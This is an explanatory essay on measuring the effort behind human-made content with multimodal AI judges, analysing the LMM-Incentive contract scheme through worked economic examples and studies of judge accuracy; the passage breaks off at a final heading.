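# Using multimodal AI models to judge how much effort a person put into content

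## What is generation effort, and why measure it with an AI?

Generation effort is the time, attention and other resources a person puts into making a piece of content. A platform that pays for illustrations can't observe this effort because it receives only the finished image file, which may have taken ten hours to draw or ten seconds to generate from a one-sentence prompt. Some recent proposals try to estimate effort from the file alone. They give the finished work to a large multimodal model (LMM), an AI model that takes in text together with images, audio or video and answers in text, and use its score as a measure of effort. *LMM-Incentive* (Wen, Kang and colleagues, 2025) proposes tying users' rewards to such a score. Google's search documentation lists an attribute called contentEffort.

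Looking closely at a picture is only of limited help in telling whether AI made it. VGen's *How to tell if an image is created with Generative AI*, a guide from a marketplace for commissioned art, lists signs such as merged fingers, mismatched irises and strands of hair that run together, but notes that some scammers paint over these mistakes. In late 2024, a blog asked its readers to sort 50 pictures into human-made and AI-generated. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that the median respondent, out of 11,123, got 60% right, where guessing gives 50%. Buyers do sometimes notice AI-generated work. The OECD's *Influencer Sells AI-Generated Art as Original, Faces Backlash and Admits Deception* (2026) describes a Brazilian influencer who sold illustrations by subscription as original work, and who admitted using AI tools after customers and artists noticed the signs.

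### Five quantities that go by the name of effort

Suppose someone writes a fifteen-word prompt for an oil painting of a harbour at dusk, accepts the first result and submits it. The picture is polished, with consistent light and the right masts reflected in the water. How much effort is in it depends on which of five quantities "effort" refers to.

Actual working time is how long the person spent on the content, with whatever tools they used. For the harbour, it is about a minute. This is the closest of the five to generation effort, though it counts an hour of concentration the same as an hour of half-watching television. Researchers with access to click records can measure it fairly directly. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured effort on the job platform Freelancer.com as the minutes between when a worker first opened a job post and when they sent an application.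 Even with the platform's internal data, they got a usable time for only about 70% of applications.

Unaided working time is the hours a skilled person would have needed to make the same work without AI. A good painter might need thirty for the harbour. Nobody worked those hours, so they have to be estimated. The research group Epoch AI does this for computer code. It showed three AI models the changes that engineers had merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository, and asked how long one experienced engineer would have needed for each without AI tools. In the second quarter of 2026, on 8% of the core contributors' working days, the day's work was estimated at 24 or more unaided hours. Actual and unaided time now clearly differ in that repository, unless the estimates, or Epoch AI's way of spreading them over days, are badly off.

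Experimental economists face the same problem. They pay participants to do standard tasks and use their output as a measure of effort, but *Artificial Effort* (2026) warns that output may now measure access to a capable AI model instead. Every model tested in the paper cost a small fraction of what a human participant would earn for the same workload at typical online pay rates.

Perceived effort is how much effort an observer believes went into a work. One viewer might think the harbour picture took a week to paint, while another, suspecting AI, might think it took seconds. Much of what shapes this belief lies outside the picture. In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 70 people, most of them students, which visible signs of effort they recognise. Videos of the process came first (23.1%), followed by time spent (15.6%) and written explanations (15.0%), with mistakes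 and early sketches lower down. The survey is small, but it suggests that a seller can change perceived effort without changing the work.

The fourth quantity is the human share of an AI-assisted work, or how much of the result came from the person. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) measures this share in terms of information. As expected, the measure is highest when the AI polishes a human draft, and it falls progressively when the AI writes from a summary, a title, or only a subject. The harbour, generated from a fifteen-word prompt, would rank near the bottom. The basic version of the measure needs the person's input and the AI model's output probabilities, and a platform with only the finished file has neither. The share also doesn't track time spent, since picking the best of 400 generated harbours could take an afternoon, but the choice carries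 at most about nine bits of information.

The last of these is quality, or how good the work is, and the harbour's is high. Observers find it hard to separate quality from origin. Chen and colleagues found that people judged their own favourite picture human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The association was about as strong when the favourite was AI-generated. Authorship and effort are different, but an observer who takes a picture's beauty as a sign that a person made it will probably also assume that the person spent some hours on it.

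Actual time can also exceed unaided time. If a beginner spends ten hours on a clumsy pencil drawing that a professional could match in one, actual time is ten times unaided time, the human share is 100%, and the quality is poor. The right measure for a payer therefore depends on what they are paying for. Someone compensating labour needs actual working time, someone pricing a handmade replacement needs unaided time, and a collector of handmade art may care mostly about the human share.

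### Why hidden effort troubles a payer

Economists distinguish two problems here by when the hidden information causes harm. Moral hazard arises after the deal, when a person can cut effort because the payer cannot see it. For example, an illustrator who agreed to spend ten hours drawing a picture for $200 can generate it instead, saving the ten hours and still collecting the fee.

Adverse selection happens before a deal, when the payer cannot tell which kind of person is accepting it. Say a buyer values a hand-drawn picture at $240 and a generated one at $20, while hand illustrators need $200 to take the job and prompt users need $5. If half the sellers are of each kind and the buyer cannot tell them apart, a picture is worth $130 to the buyer on average. Hand illustrators won't work for $130, so they leave. Only generated pictures remain, the price drops to $20 or less, and the buyer and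 the illustrators miss a trade that would have benefited both.

The argument applies only if the buyer cares how the picture was made. If the two pictures are equally good and the buyer just wants something to hang, the $240 doesn't apply and there is no loss. Real markets include both situations. Stanford's Graduate School of Business describes an image marketplace that allowed generative AI. It received 78% more images each month than comparable markets without AI, and its number of non-AI artists fell by 23%. Adverse selection could explain why those artists left, but so could competition from cheaper suppliers, and these figures don't distinguish between the two.

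A contract cannot depend on effort the payer never observes, so payers use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. Word counts and logged hours are proxies, and so was the tailored job application. Galdin and Silbert found that before ChatGPT, the same worker wrote a more tailored proposal when spending longer on it, and time spent predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job well. Employers acted as if they knew this, since a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved the chance of being hired as much as a bid about $26 lower, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250.

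Tailoring was a useful proxy for effort because it took time. Freelancer.com then introduced a tool that writes proposals with an AI model, and among proposals written with it, the more tailored ones had taken less time. Employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell to about $15. A proxy for effort becomes less reliable as it gets easier to produce without the effort, and generative AI has made that easier for nearly every kind of content.

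### What an AI judge is

Galdin and Silbert had more than a million proposals to score, too many for people to read, so they had an AI model give each one 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine questions. A language or multimodal model prompted to give a work a score or an estimate is called an AI judge.

The prompt usually contains an instruction, a criterion or scoring guide, sometimes a few worked examples, and the work itself. In its prompt, which is published in full, Epoch AI asks the model to act as an expert forecaster and estimate how long the work would take unaided, not how long it actually took. Epoch AI lists what to count (design, testing, debugging) and what to leave out (meetings, waiting for review). It also warns that lines of code are a weak signal, because a 500-line mechanical rename is quick and a 60-line change to subtle logic can take a day. The model also gets the change's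 title and description, line counts and a sample of the code. It reasons through the steps, then gives a single estimate in hours.

Small choices in the prompt can affect the grades an AI gives. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) had GPT-4o grade image captions on how interesting, effortful and accurate they were. When they asked for all three grades at once, the model sometimes returned identical grades with identical justifications, so they switched to a separate prompt for each criterion.

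A judge can score one work at a time or compare several. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists the usual formats: a single score from 1 to 5, a choice between two candidates (with or without ties), and a ranking of a whole batch. Single scores are the easiest to convert into payment. Comparisons give only an order, which would be enough to divide a fixed prize pool but not to pay by the hour. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that forced choices can also overstate the evidence for a difference in quality, since the judge must name a winner even when two works deserve the same score. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that distracting features unrelated to quality sway comparisons more easily than single scores.

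AI judges appeal to payers mostly for practical reasons. They are cheap (under $12 to grade every caption in Almog and colleagues' experiment, compared with $6,480 for human graders) and fast enough to allow payment on the spot. Payers can also use the same model and prompt for every submission, a consistency that is hard to get from human graders, who tire and change over time.

### Getting the order right and getting the hours right

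Tests of such judges often use two statistics. As an invented example, suppose five illustrations took 1, 2, 4, 5 and 20 hours to make, and three judges estimate the hours.

| Illustration | Actual hours | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| R | 4 | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| S | 5 | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| T | 20 | 60 | 8 | 20 |
| Rank correlation | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
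| Log correlation | | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Rank correlation (Spearman's rho) measures how well two lists agree on order, from -1 to 1. With no ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's places in the two lists. Judge C swaps R and S, so Σd² is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Log correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation after taking the logarithm of every number. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 1 hour to 2 is as large as the step from 10 to 20, so ratios matter rather than differences, and the one very long job does not dominate the result. The swap barely lowers Judge C's log correlation, because 4 and 5 hours are close as a ratio.

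If people were paid $20 an hour based on each judge's estimates, Judge A would triple the bill despite its perfect correlations. Judge B gets the order exactly right and the total nearly right (30 hours against 32), but its estimates would pay $80 instead of $20 for the one-hour picture and $160 instead of $400 for the twenty-hour one. Overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones is called compression. Judge C is the only one a payer should use, even though it has the worst rank correlation of the three.

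The same thing happens with real judges. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared three multimodal models' ratings of answers about images with human ratings on a five-point scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings correlated most strongly with the human ratings (0.46) and matched them exactly 32% of the time. Phi-4, a smaller model, had the lowest correlation (0.30) but matched slightly more often, at 34%. Gemini also put more than 99% of its probability on a single score in 83% of cases, so its confidence did little to indicate whether the score was right.

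Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not show whether its answers are accurate either. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had a small model, LLaMA-3-8B, score 300 answers three times each on a scale of 0 to 100. All three scores were identical for 97.3% of the answers. But the scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters and were 23 points too high on average, although the humans agreed closely with one another. Larger models do better, but they can still be consistent without being accurate. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that repeated their verdicts almost perfectly while clearly favouring an answer for its position in the prompt.

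Adding more judges can mislead in the same way. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges agreed with each other on how comprehensive a legal analysis was far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet each AI judge correlated only weakly with the human average. Those weak correlations may partly reflect the humans' disagreement with each other. Epoch AI's three models largely agreed on which code changes would take longer, with log correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but on the median change the highest estimate of hours was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI had no record of how long the same work would have taken without AI, so the models' agreement doesn't show which of them, if any, estimated the hours correctly.

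## How does a payment scheme built on an AI's effort judgement work?

*LMM-Incentive* would tie people's pay to an AI's judgement of effort, whereas nobody's pay is affected when Epoch AI's three models disagree about the hours behind a code change. Wen and colleagues designed the scheme for "Web 3.0" platforms, where people own the content they post and collect rewards for it through a blockchain. They worry that some users will collect rewards for low-quality content that took little effort.

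The scheme addresses adverse selection by having each user pick one contract from a menu, and moral hazard by having an AI judge score what the user submits. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) distinguishes mechanism design, which gives people reasons to report truthfully, from contract design, which gives them reasons to exert effort. Wen and colleagues need some of both, because users have to reveal what kind of producer they are through their choice of contract and then do the work. Most of their economic model concerns the choice of contract.

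### The menu of contracts

Each user has a reputation, written φ (phi). The user knows it and the platform doesn't, which is a little odd, since platforms usually keep the record of reputations themselves. The platform publishes pairs of a quality Q and a reward R, one pair for each level of reputation. A user who picks a pair and delivers it gets a utility (net benefit) of

fφR − κQ

where κ (kappa) is the cost to the user of producing one unit of quality, and f is a positive constant that scales the value of the reward. Reputation multiplies the reward, so the same payment is worth twice as much to a user with reputation 10 as to a user with reputation 5. Dividing everything by fφ gives R − (κ/fφ)Q, which is perhaps an easier way to read the formula. A user with a high reputation behaves exactly like someone who can produce quality cheaply.

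The platform's utility from the same pair is

η ln(Q − I + 1) − R

where η (eta) is the weight the platform puts on quality, I is the lowest quality it accepts, and ln is the natural logarithm. At the lowest acceptable quality the logarithm is zero, so the platform gets nothing for its money. Above that, each improvement is worth less than the one before. With I at 0, going from quality 0 to 1 is worth 0.69η to the platform, and going from 5 to 6 is worth 0.15η. The platform can't see any one user's reputation but knows how common each level is, and it tries to maximise its average utility over all users.

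Two conditions restrict the menu. The participation constraint (Wen and colleagues call it individual rationality) requires that a user who takes the pair meant for them doesn't lose by it:

fφR(φ) − κQ(φ) ≥ 0

Incentive compatibility requires that no user does better with a pair meant for someone else. For every other reputation level φ′,

fφR(φ) − κQ(φ) ≥ fφR(φ′) − κQ(φ′)

The platform only has to check that the user with the lowest reputation is willing to participate. Every other user could take that user's pair at the same cost and would value its reward more, so if the pair is worth taking for the lowest-reputation user, it is worth taking for everyone. Incentive compatibility guarantees that each user's own pair is at least as good for them as that one.

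### A worked example with two users

Suppose f is 1, κ is 2, and there are two types of user, with reputations 5 and 10. The menu sets the required quality at 2 for the low type and 6 for the high type.

Quality 2 costs the low type 2 × 2 = 4, and each unit of reward is worth 5 to them, so the reward must be at least 4/5, or 0.8. Suppose the platform pays exactly that. The high type, who values each unit of reward at 10, would gain 10 × 0.8 − 4 = 4 from this easy pair. They will choose the hard pair only if they gain at least as much from it, so its reward R must make 10R − 12 at least 4, which means R is at least 1.6. The low type gains nothing from the easy pair, so to keep them from choosing the hard one, 5R − 12 can't be above 0, which means R is at most 2.4. Any R from 1.6 to 2.4 meets both conditions, and a platform trying to save money pays 1.6.

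| What the user does | Gain, reputation 5 | Gain, reputation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the easy pair (quality 2, reward 0.8) and delivers it | 0 | 4 |
| Takes the hard pair (quality 6, reward 1.6) and delivers it | −4 | 4 |
| Takes the hard pair, delivers quality 2, and the judge scores it as 6 | 4 | 12 |

If the platform could see reputations, it would pay the high type only 1.2, which just covers their cost. Economists call the other 0.4 an information rent, which the platform pays because it can't tell the types apart. The same effect appears in Wen and colleagues' simulations, where a platform with complete information does significantly better than one using their scheme. They treat complete information as an unrealistic ideal.

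If the judge makes one mistake, as in the bottom row of the table, the high type's gain triples, and the low type, who had no interest in the hard pair, now wants it. The platform may not notice, because the judge's score is its only measure of quality. If η is 2 and I is 0, giving a reward of 1.6 leaves the platform with 2.29 when the quality is 6 and 0.60 when it is 2, but the platform records 2.29 in both cases.

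The constraints do not prevent a user from choosing quality 6 and delivering 2, because they compare pairs on the assumption that users deliver what they choose. Wen and colleagues rely on the judge to catch this, but do not model how often it does.

Under the simplest rule, the platform pays only if the score reaches the promised quality. Suppose work of quality 2 passes as quality 6 with probability p. The high type then gains 16p − 4 on average by cutting corners, against 4 for honest work, and the low type gains 8p − 4, against 0. Both do better by cheating if p is above one half. A judge that is wrong less than half the time may be achievable, but it isn't enough, because users can also submit something that takes almost no effort, such as the first output of an image generator. The high type gains by doing this if the chance of passing exceeds one quarter, and the low type gains if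 there is any chance at all.

The scheme also suffers when the judge rejects honest work. If it fails honest quality-6 work one time in five and never fails quality-2 work, the high type's expected gain from the hard pair drops from 4 to 0.8. The easy pair still gives an expected gain of 4, so the high type switches to it. Getting them to choose the hard pair again would take a reward of 2.0.

The scheme has another weakness if users can submit more than once, because the high type then gains more from easy pairs. One hard pair costs them 12 and gains them 4, while three easy pairs cost the same in total and gain them 12. Even at 2.4, the most the platform can pay without attracting the low type, the hard pair only matches the gain from three easy pairs. The model allows one submission per user, so this problem doesn't arise there, but it probably would on a real platform.

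### What the judge looks at

Wen and colleagues' judge is an agent built on GPT-5. They give it a few example evaluations (few-shot prompting), then ask it to work through each new item step by step before rating it (chain-of-thought prompting). In practice, they also add the instruction "Please directly output the quality rating" to speed things up. This seems to undo much of the step-by-step prompting, which is useful because the model writes out its reasoning before giving a rating. GPT-5 can reason before it gives a visible answer, so the loss may be small, but they don't report a comparison of results with and without the added instruction.

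In the paper's examples, the model rates images made with Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, mainly on clarity and aesthetics. The researchers write that the platform can use these ratings to monitor how much effort users put in.

That step from quality to effort depends entirely on the term κQ. In the model, each unit of quality takes the user κ units of effort, so a judge that measures quality also measures effort. The harbour picture is a counterexample outside the model, and so are the Stable Diffusion images in the paper's demonstration, whose clarity and aesthetics don't reveal how long anyone spent on them.

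Suppose a user with reputation 5 has an image generator, which lowers their κ from 2 to 0.1. They gain 5 × 1.6 − 0.6 = 7.4 from the hard pair and 3.8 from the easy one, so they take the hard pair and deliver quality 6. Nobody has cheated, and the judge has scored the picture correctly. The scheme has worked if the platform only wants good pictures, but if it wanted to reward human effort, it has paid in full for almost no effort. A more accurate judge of quality wouldn't have helped.

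The menu doesn't solve this problem either, because it separates users by reputation, with κ assumed to be the same for everyone. Generative AI has made κ the thing that differs most between users. A platform could design a menu around users' hidden κ instead. But that menu would separate users only by how easily they produce quality, so the user with the image generator would get the best pair on it.

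### When the scores come out in the wrong order

In the usual version of this problem, the platform chooses both Q and the reward in every pair. In *LMM-Incentive*, the judge first calculates Q for each type of user, and the platform then looks for rewards to go with those scores. The platform therefore doesn't control Q, and the high type can score lower than the low type.

The standard way to simplify the problem requires Q to rise with reputation. Wen and colleagues point out that users with high reputations sometimes produce low-quality content unintentionally, so they drop this requirement but keep the incentive constraints. This doesn't work, because those constraints already imply that Q rises with reputation.

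To see why, call the low type 1 and the high type 2. Rearranged, the high type's constraint is

fφ₂(R₂ − R₁) ≥ κ(Q₂ − Q₁)

and the low type's is

fφ₁(R₂ − R₁) ≤ κ(Q₂ − Q₁)

Together the two constraints give f(φ₂ − φ₁)(R₂ − R₁) ≥ 0. Since φ₂ is larger than φ₁, the high type's reward can't be below the low type's. The left side of the low type's constraint is then zero or more, so the right side must be too, which means Q₂ can't be below Q₁. If the judge scores the high type's work below the low type's, no rewards satisfy both constraints.

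The example shows this with the scores swapped, so that the low type's work gets 6 and the high type's gets 2. The high type will choose their own pair only if R₂ is at least R₁ − 0.8, and the low type will choose theirs only if R₂ is at most R₁ − 1.6, so no rewards satisfy both conditions. This happens because reward matters more to the high type, relative to the cost of producing quality. Any premium big enough for the low type to accept the harder job will make the high type want that job even more.

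The scores are less likely to come out in the right order when there are more types, because they must not fall from one type to the next. If the scores were unrelated to reputation, two types would be in the right order half the time, and five types one time in 120. Real scores would presumably be in the right order more often, since reputation should carry some information about quality. But where two types produce work of similar quality, a small error by the judge is enough to reverse their order.

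The standard repairs are to average the scores of many works from each type, or to merge the types that came out in the wrong order and offer them a single pair. With merging, the platform decides what quality to ask for and uses the judge only to check whether users deliver it, which is arguably a more sensible use of the judge.

### Setting the rewards by reinforcement learning

Wen and colleagues set the rewards with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical payoff for each, and gradually favours those with the highest payoffs. The program's inputs are the judge's scores, the lowest acceptable quality, the unit cost κ, and the number, shares and reputations of the types. With two types, it takes nine numbers as input and proposes two rewards. Its payoff is the platform's expected utility if the proposal satisfies all the constraints, and 0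 otherwise. When the scores are in the wrong order, no proposal satisfies the constraints, so the payoff is always 0 and the program can't learn which rewards are better.

The learning algorithm is a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that limits how much each update can change the program's behaviour. The variant uses a "mixture of experts", which is a set of small networks with a gate that selects which to use for a given input.

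It isn't obvious that the problem needs learning at all. Once the judge has fixed the scores, the platform can only increase its utility by paying less, so the best menu is the cheapest one that satisfies the constraints. If the scores rise with reputation, this has an exact solution. The lowest type gets κQ₁/(fφ₁), and each higher type gets the reward of the type below plus a supplement:

Rₖ = Rₖ₋₁ + κ(Qₖ − Qₖ₋₁)/(fφₖ)

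In the example this gives 0.8 and then 0.8 + 8/10 = 1.6. Wen and colleagues argue that traditional methods would need redesigning because quantities such as η and κ change over time. But η doesn't appear in the formula, and a new value of κ can go straight in. Learning would be more useful if the platform had to discover users' costs from their behaviour, but here the program receives κ as an input.

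The simulations use two types, with κ drawn at random between 1 and 3, the low reputation between 5 and 10, and the high reputation between 10 and 15 (the paper's text swaps the labels "maximum" and "minimum"). On test cases, the platform earned 21.75 ± 16.30 with the mixture-of-experts version and 20.63 ± 16.16 with ordinary PPO. The difference of 1.12 is about 7% of either spread. If the ± figures are standard deviations over independent test cases, each method would need roughly 1,700 cases for a difference that small to be two standard errors from zero, or fewer if both methods ran on the same cases. Some of the spread must come from the random settings, since a platform with expensive users will earn less whatever algorithm it uses.

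The speed results are similarly close. The new version converged after nine and a half minutes, about seven seconds sooner than ordinary PPO, but its whole run took nine minutes longer. Other algorithms did clearly worse, and SAC, a widely used alternative, ended slightly below zero. A baseline that offers all users identical contracts scored exactly 0, with no spread. That score is probably the penalty for breaking the constraints, because equal rewards for unequal scores always break one of them. The comparison doesn't include the exact solution, so it's hard to say how close any method came to the best possible menu.

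All of these numbers measure how well a program sets rewards for given scores, not whether the scores are right. To save time and money, Wen and colleagues trained the program on a simulator that generates evaluation results in place of the judge. They write that the real judge "can" replace the simulator at the test stage, but they report no results that depend on this replacement. They also had no users and did not compare any score with the effort a person had put into a piece of content. For future work, they propose fine-tuning the judge on real-world data to make its evaluations more accurate.

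The finished contract was deployed as a small program in a development environment for Ethereum, a blockchain platform. It stores the owner's address, the user's identifier and wallet address, the evaluation and the reward. Only the owner can trigger a payment, and a flag prevents the same reward from going out twice. This makes the transfer of money dependable, but the program accepts the evaluation score without checking it, so a wrong score would lead to a wrong payment.

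*Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (2025) examined user behaviour on Farcaster, a real Web 3.0 social network where users can earn several kinds of crypto token. Each reward in one token, DEGEN, was associated with about 13 additional posts a week, and each reward in another, MOXIE, with about 57 additional replies. Neither was associated with better quality as measured by likes and re-posts, though these are crude measures. No AI judge scored those posts for effort, so the finding isn't direct evidence against *LMM-Incentive*, which is partly meant to prevent users from posting more without improving quality. But it suggests that the number of submissions, which *LMM-Incentive*'s model leaves out, is one of the first things users change when rewards are introduced.

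### Related schemes before and after

No published follow-up seems to have tried *LMM-Incentive* with real users or compared its model's effort judgements with recorded hours. The earlier schemes it builds on use large models for purposes other than measuring human effort.

The factors of clarity and aesthetics come from Du, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning With LLMs Interaction For Distributed Diffusion Model Services*, which shares some researchers with *LMM-Incentive*. It dealt with image generation split between a server and users' devices, where the operator has to decide how many processing steps to run on each. The best choice depends on how satisfied users are with the pictures, and asking them constantly would be expensive. Du and colleagues instead had language-model agents stand in for the users and estimate how much a viewer would like a picture. Each agent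 had an assigned personality, so one playing an outgoing person might prefer a picture of a busy street café to one of a man reading alone. Wen and colleagues used the same criteria to judge the maker's effort instead of the viewer's satisfaction, and gave no separate evidence that they work for that purpose.

The combination of a menu and an AI judge also appeared earlier, in *Vision Language Model-Empowered Contract Theory for AIGC Task Allocation in Teleoperation* (Zhan, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which deals with machines that people operate remotely at night. The camera images are too dark, so a server brightens them with an AI model, and difficult images need a model that was more expensive to train. The server doesn't know in advance how difficult the images will be. It offers a menu of performance levels and prices, and an agent based on ChatGPT rates each image as easy or difficult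 and picks the matching item. Here the server does choose the required performance, which is about 1.39 for easy images and 1.65 for difficult ones with the paper's settings, so the ordering problem in *LMM-Incentive* doesn't arise.

Unlike Wen and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues also compared their judge with people. Five people voted on the difficulty of each image, and a system using their votes performed almost identically to one using ChatGPT's ratings. In simulation, the scheme raised the machine operators' average utility by 11 to 12% and the servers' by about 1 to 2%, compared with having no menu. Two weaknesses are relevant to effort scoring. The judge tended to call an image difficult when it was uncertain, and the participation constraint for easy images often failed, in which case the operator didn't pay. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the menu promises a fixed performance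 while actual performance varies from image to image, which may well explain many of those failures. A menu that promises rewards for human work of quality 6 would face the same variation.

A year later, the same team turned to hidden effort itself in *Learning to Incentivize* (Zhan, Dong and colleagues, 2025), although the effort was a machine's. A company brightens images with a diffusion model, which improves a picture over many small steps. More steps cost the company more and change the odds of a good result, but the customer sees only the picture. The customer pays a bonus based on quality, which can be measured here because a properly lit version of each scene exists for comparison. The customer doesn't know the company's costs, so the method first tries 100 rounds of random contracts and records how the company responds. A language model then repeatedly improves a program that uses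 those records to infer the costs and the link between steps and quality. In simulation, the resulting contracts raised the customer's utility by 5 to 40% over alternatives.

In this scheme, the customer pays for results that become more likely with effort, rather than having an AI judge estimate the effort. Economists usually handle moral hazard this way. The customer uses past behaviour to estimate how strongly effort and results are linked. That link is much harder to estimate for human content than for a diffusion model, whose steps can be counted and whose settings stay fixed. People differ in skill, change their tools, and have no reference picture showing what they should have produced.

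*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) suggests a more modest role for a cheap, unreliable score. In the paper, a customer pays for a good AI model but worries that the provider is secretly running a cheaper one. The customer gets a coarse evaluation of every answer and can also pay for a careful one. The contract specifies in advance what to pay after each coarse result and when to buy a careful evaluation. The aim is to minimize total cost while making it worthwhile for the provider to use the better model. For human work, a multimodal model's score could be the coarse evaluation, and the careful one might involve asking for sketches or an edit history. Nobody seems to have tested this version, and it would still need a careful evaluation that reveals effort.

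A platform can also pay people without judging how they made their content. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) assumes that a platform can't distinguish one person's work from another's AI-generated equivalent. It bases compensation on the revenue a work later brings in, and the main thing the platform has to set is a threshold. Paying afterwards avoids a weakness of paying in advance based on past performance, which people can exploit by submitting large amounts of AI-generated or careless work. The scheme aims to encourage human-made content that is economically valuable. A slow, careful drawing that nobody buys would earn its maker no compensation, and the harbour picture would qualify if it sold well enough.

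## What can a finished work reveal about the effort behind it?

Outside *LMM-Incentive*'s model, the quality of a picture depends on the maker's effort, skill, tools and luck. A judge that sees only the picture can't separate effort from the other three.

### Two ways to make the same picture

Suppose a picture of a given standard takes 5 hours by hand or half an hour with AI. Half of the people who submit such pictures use each method, and the results look alike. A judge that guesses the average working time, 2.75 hours, is wrong by 2.25 hours every time. If it guesses 5 hours instead, it is exactly right for half the pictures and wrong by 4.5 hours for the rest, so its average error is still 2.25 hours. Any guess between half an hour and 5 hours gives the same average error. A more capable judge wouldn't do any better, because the picture doesn't show which method was used.

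At $20 an hour, if the judge guesses 2.75 hours for everyone, each person gets $55. The total is right, but each person who worked by hand should have received $100 and each AI user $10. Some of the hand painters will presumably leave. Once AI users make nine pictures in ten, the average working time is 0.95 hours, so the judge should give the same file about a third of its earlier score. The right estimate depends on who is submitting, which a judge can't learn from one file.

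Clues in the picture help if the results don't look quite alike. The median reader in the blog's 50-picture test got 60% right. A judge with that accuracy that always chose the more likely of the two times would be off by 4.5 hours on 40% of the pictures, an average error of 1.8 hours. At 95% accuracy, the average error would be about 14 minutes. But this only works because the example has just two possible working times. Real working times vary continuously, and knowing that someone painted a picture by hand doesn't tell the judge whether they were fast or slow.

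A slightly more realistic version treats quality as a product:

quality = hours × skill × tools × luck

Suppose the four factors vary independently, by equal amounts, and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale. Working time then accounts for a quarter of the variation in log quality, and the correlation between the logs of the true hours and the best possible estimates is 0.5. The estimates are also heavily compressed toward the typical value. Someone who worked 16 times as long as the typical person would, on average, get an estimate of only twice the typical hours (the fourth root of 16). Even a judge that makes no mistakes would show this compression, because it can't tell long hours from high skill, better tools or good luck.

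Luck probably has the smallest effect of the four, though not zero. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review of the psychology of AI art, says that more time usually produces better work, other things being equal, but that a moment of inspiration can occasionally produce something excellent very quickly.

Unaided working time is easier to estimate because it fixes the skill and tools in advance. In the two-way example, it is 5 hours for every picture. But a platform that wants to pay for actual hours can't use that figure, because it would pay the AI users for ten times the hours they worked.

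### Block towers

People can be good at judging how much work went into an object when skill and tools hardly vary. *Explaining intuitive difficulty judgments by modeling physical effort and risk* (2019) describes earlier work by Gweon and colleagues, who showed people only still photographs of structures made from toy blocks. Adults' estimates of difficulty closely tracked how long each structure takes to build, and even preschool children were quite accurate at judging which of two structures was harder to make.

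A photograph of a block structure is close to an ideal case for judging effort. Somebody had to place every block, so the photograph shows roughly how many actions the builder took, and a tall tower needs more care than a line on the floor. Most adults stack blocks at similar speeds, so the number of blocks also gives a rough idea of how long the work took. Fine cross-hatching in a pen drawing used to show effort in much the same way, because each line took a stroke of the pen. Detail doesn't indicate effort in a picture made with an image generator, because a densely detailed picture takes the user no longer to make than a plain one.

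When skill varies, people seem to estimate it together with effort. *Replication of Experiment 1 by Xiang, Vélez & Gershman (2023, JEP:G)* (Zimmerman, 2025) describes a model in which an observer infers a person's competence and effort jointly from their results. In the original experiment, this model was better than the alternatives at predicting participants' judgements of whether a joint activity would succeed. But the model describes what people conclude, so its success doesn't show that they correctly judge how much of a result came from competence and how much from effort.

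### Illustrations with recorded working time

The closest to a direct test on pictures is an experiment at the University of Hong Kong. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, had 219 professional and student artists each illustrate two passages from novels, with a limit of 150 minutes per illustration. Everyone made the first illustration without AI. For the second, 168 of them could use an image generator and the other 51 could not. The artists recorded their whole process on video, and the researchers took a snapshot of the work every 15 minutes. Experts scored the snapshots and finished pictures from 0 to 100, without knowing who had used AI.

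Artists using AI reached an average score of 53 after 15 minutes, while those working without it needed 60 minutes. If a set of pictures all had that score and half were made each way, a judge who had only the score could guess 37.5 minutes for every picture and be wrong by 22.5 minutes each time.

Pictures generally improved as artists worked on them, but among finished pictures, working time was only weakly related to quality. For artists working without AI, each additional 10 minutes was associated with a score about 0.3 points higher on a 100-point scale. For those using AI, there was practically no relationship.

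The weak link between working time and quality without AI has at least two plausible causes. First, artists tended to stop when the last 15 minutes had brought little improvement, so a fast artist and a slow one could finish at similar quality after very different amounts of time. Second, many of them worked right up to the limit, and a link is hard to detect when most people spend about the same time. The second cause can't explain the result with AI, because the working times of people with access to the tool varied widely. Their times formed two clusters, one around 60 minutes and one near the limit, but their quality scores formed a single cluster.

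AI also made it harder for a platform to correct for skill by looking at a person's earlier work. In the group that never used AI, scores on the first and second illustrations had a correlation of 0.43. Among the artists who adopted AI for the second, the correlation was 0.13, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

These results concern a single quality score, and the pictures may contain more evidence of working time than the score does. The experts never guessed how long each picture took, and no published study seems to have asked an AI judge to do so. Chen, Gong and colleagues have usable recordings from 146 of the artists, so testing an AI judge this way would be fairly easy. The test would only cover pictures that took up to two and a half hours, so it wouldn't show how a judge handles a painting that took a month.

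### What the maker knows and the audience doesn't

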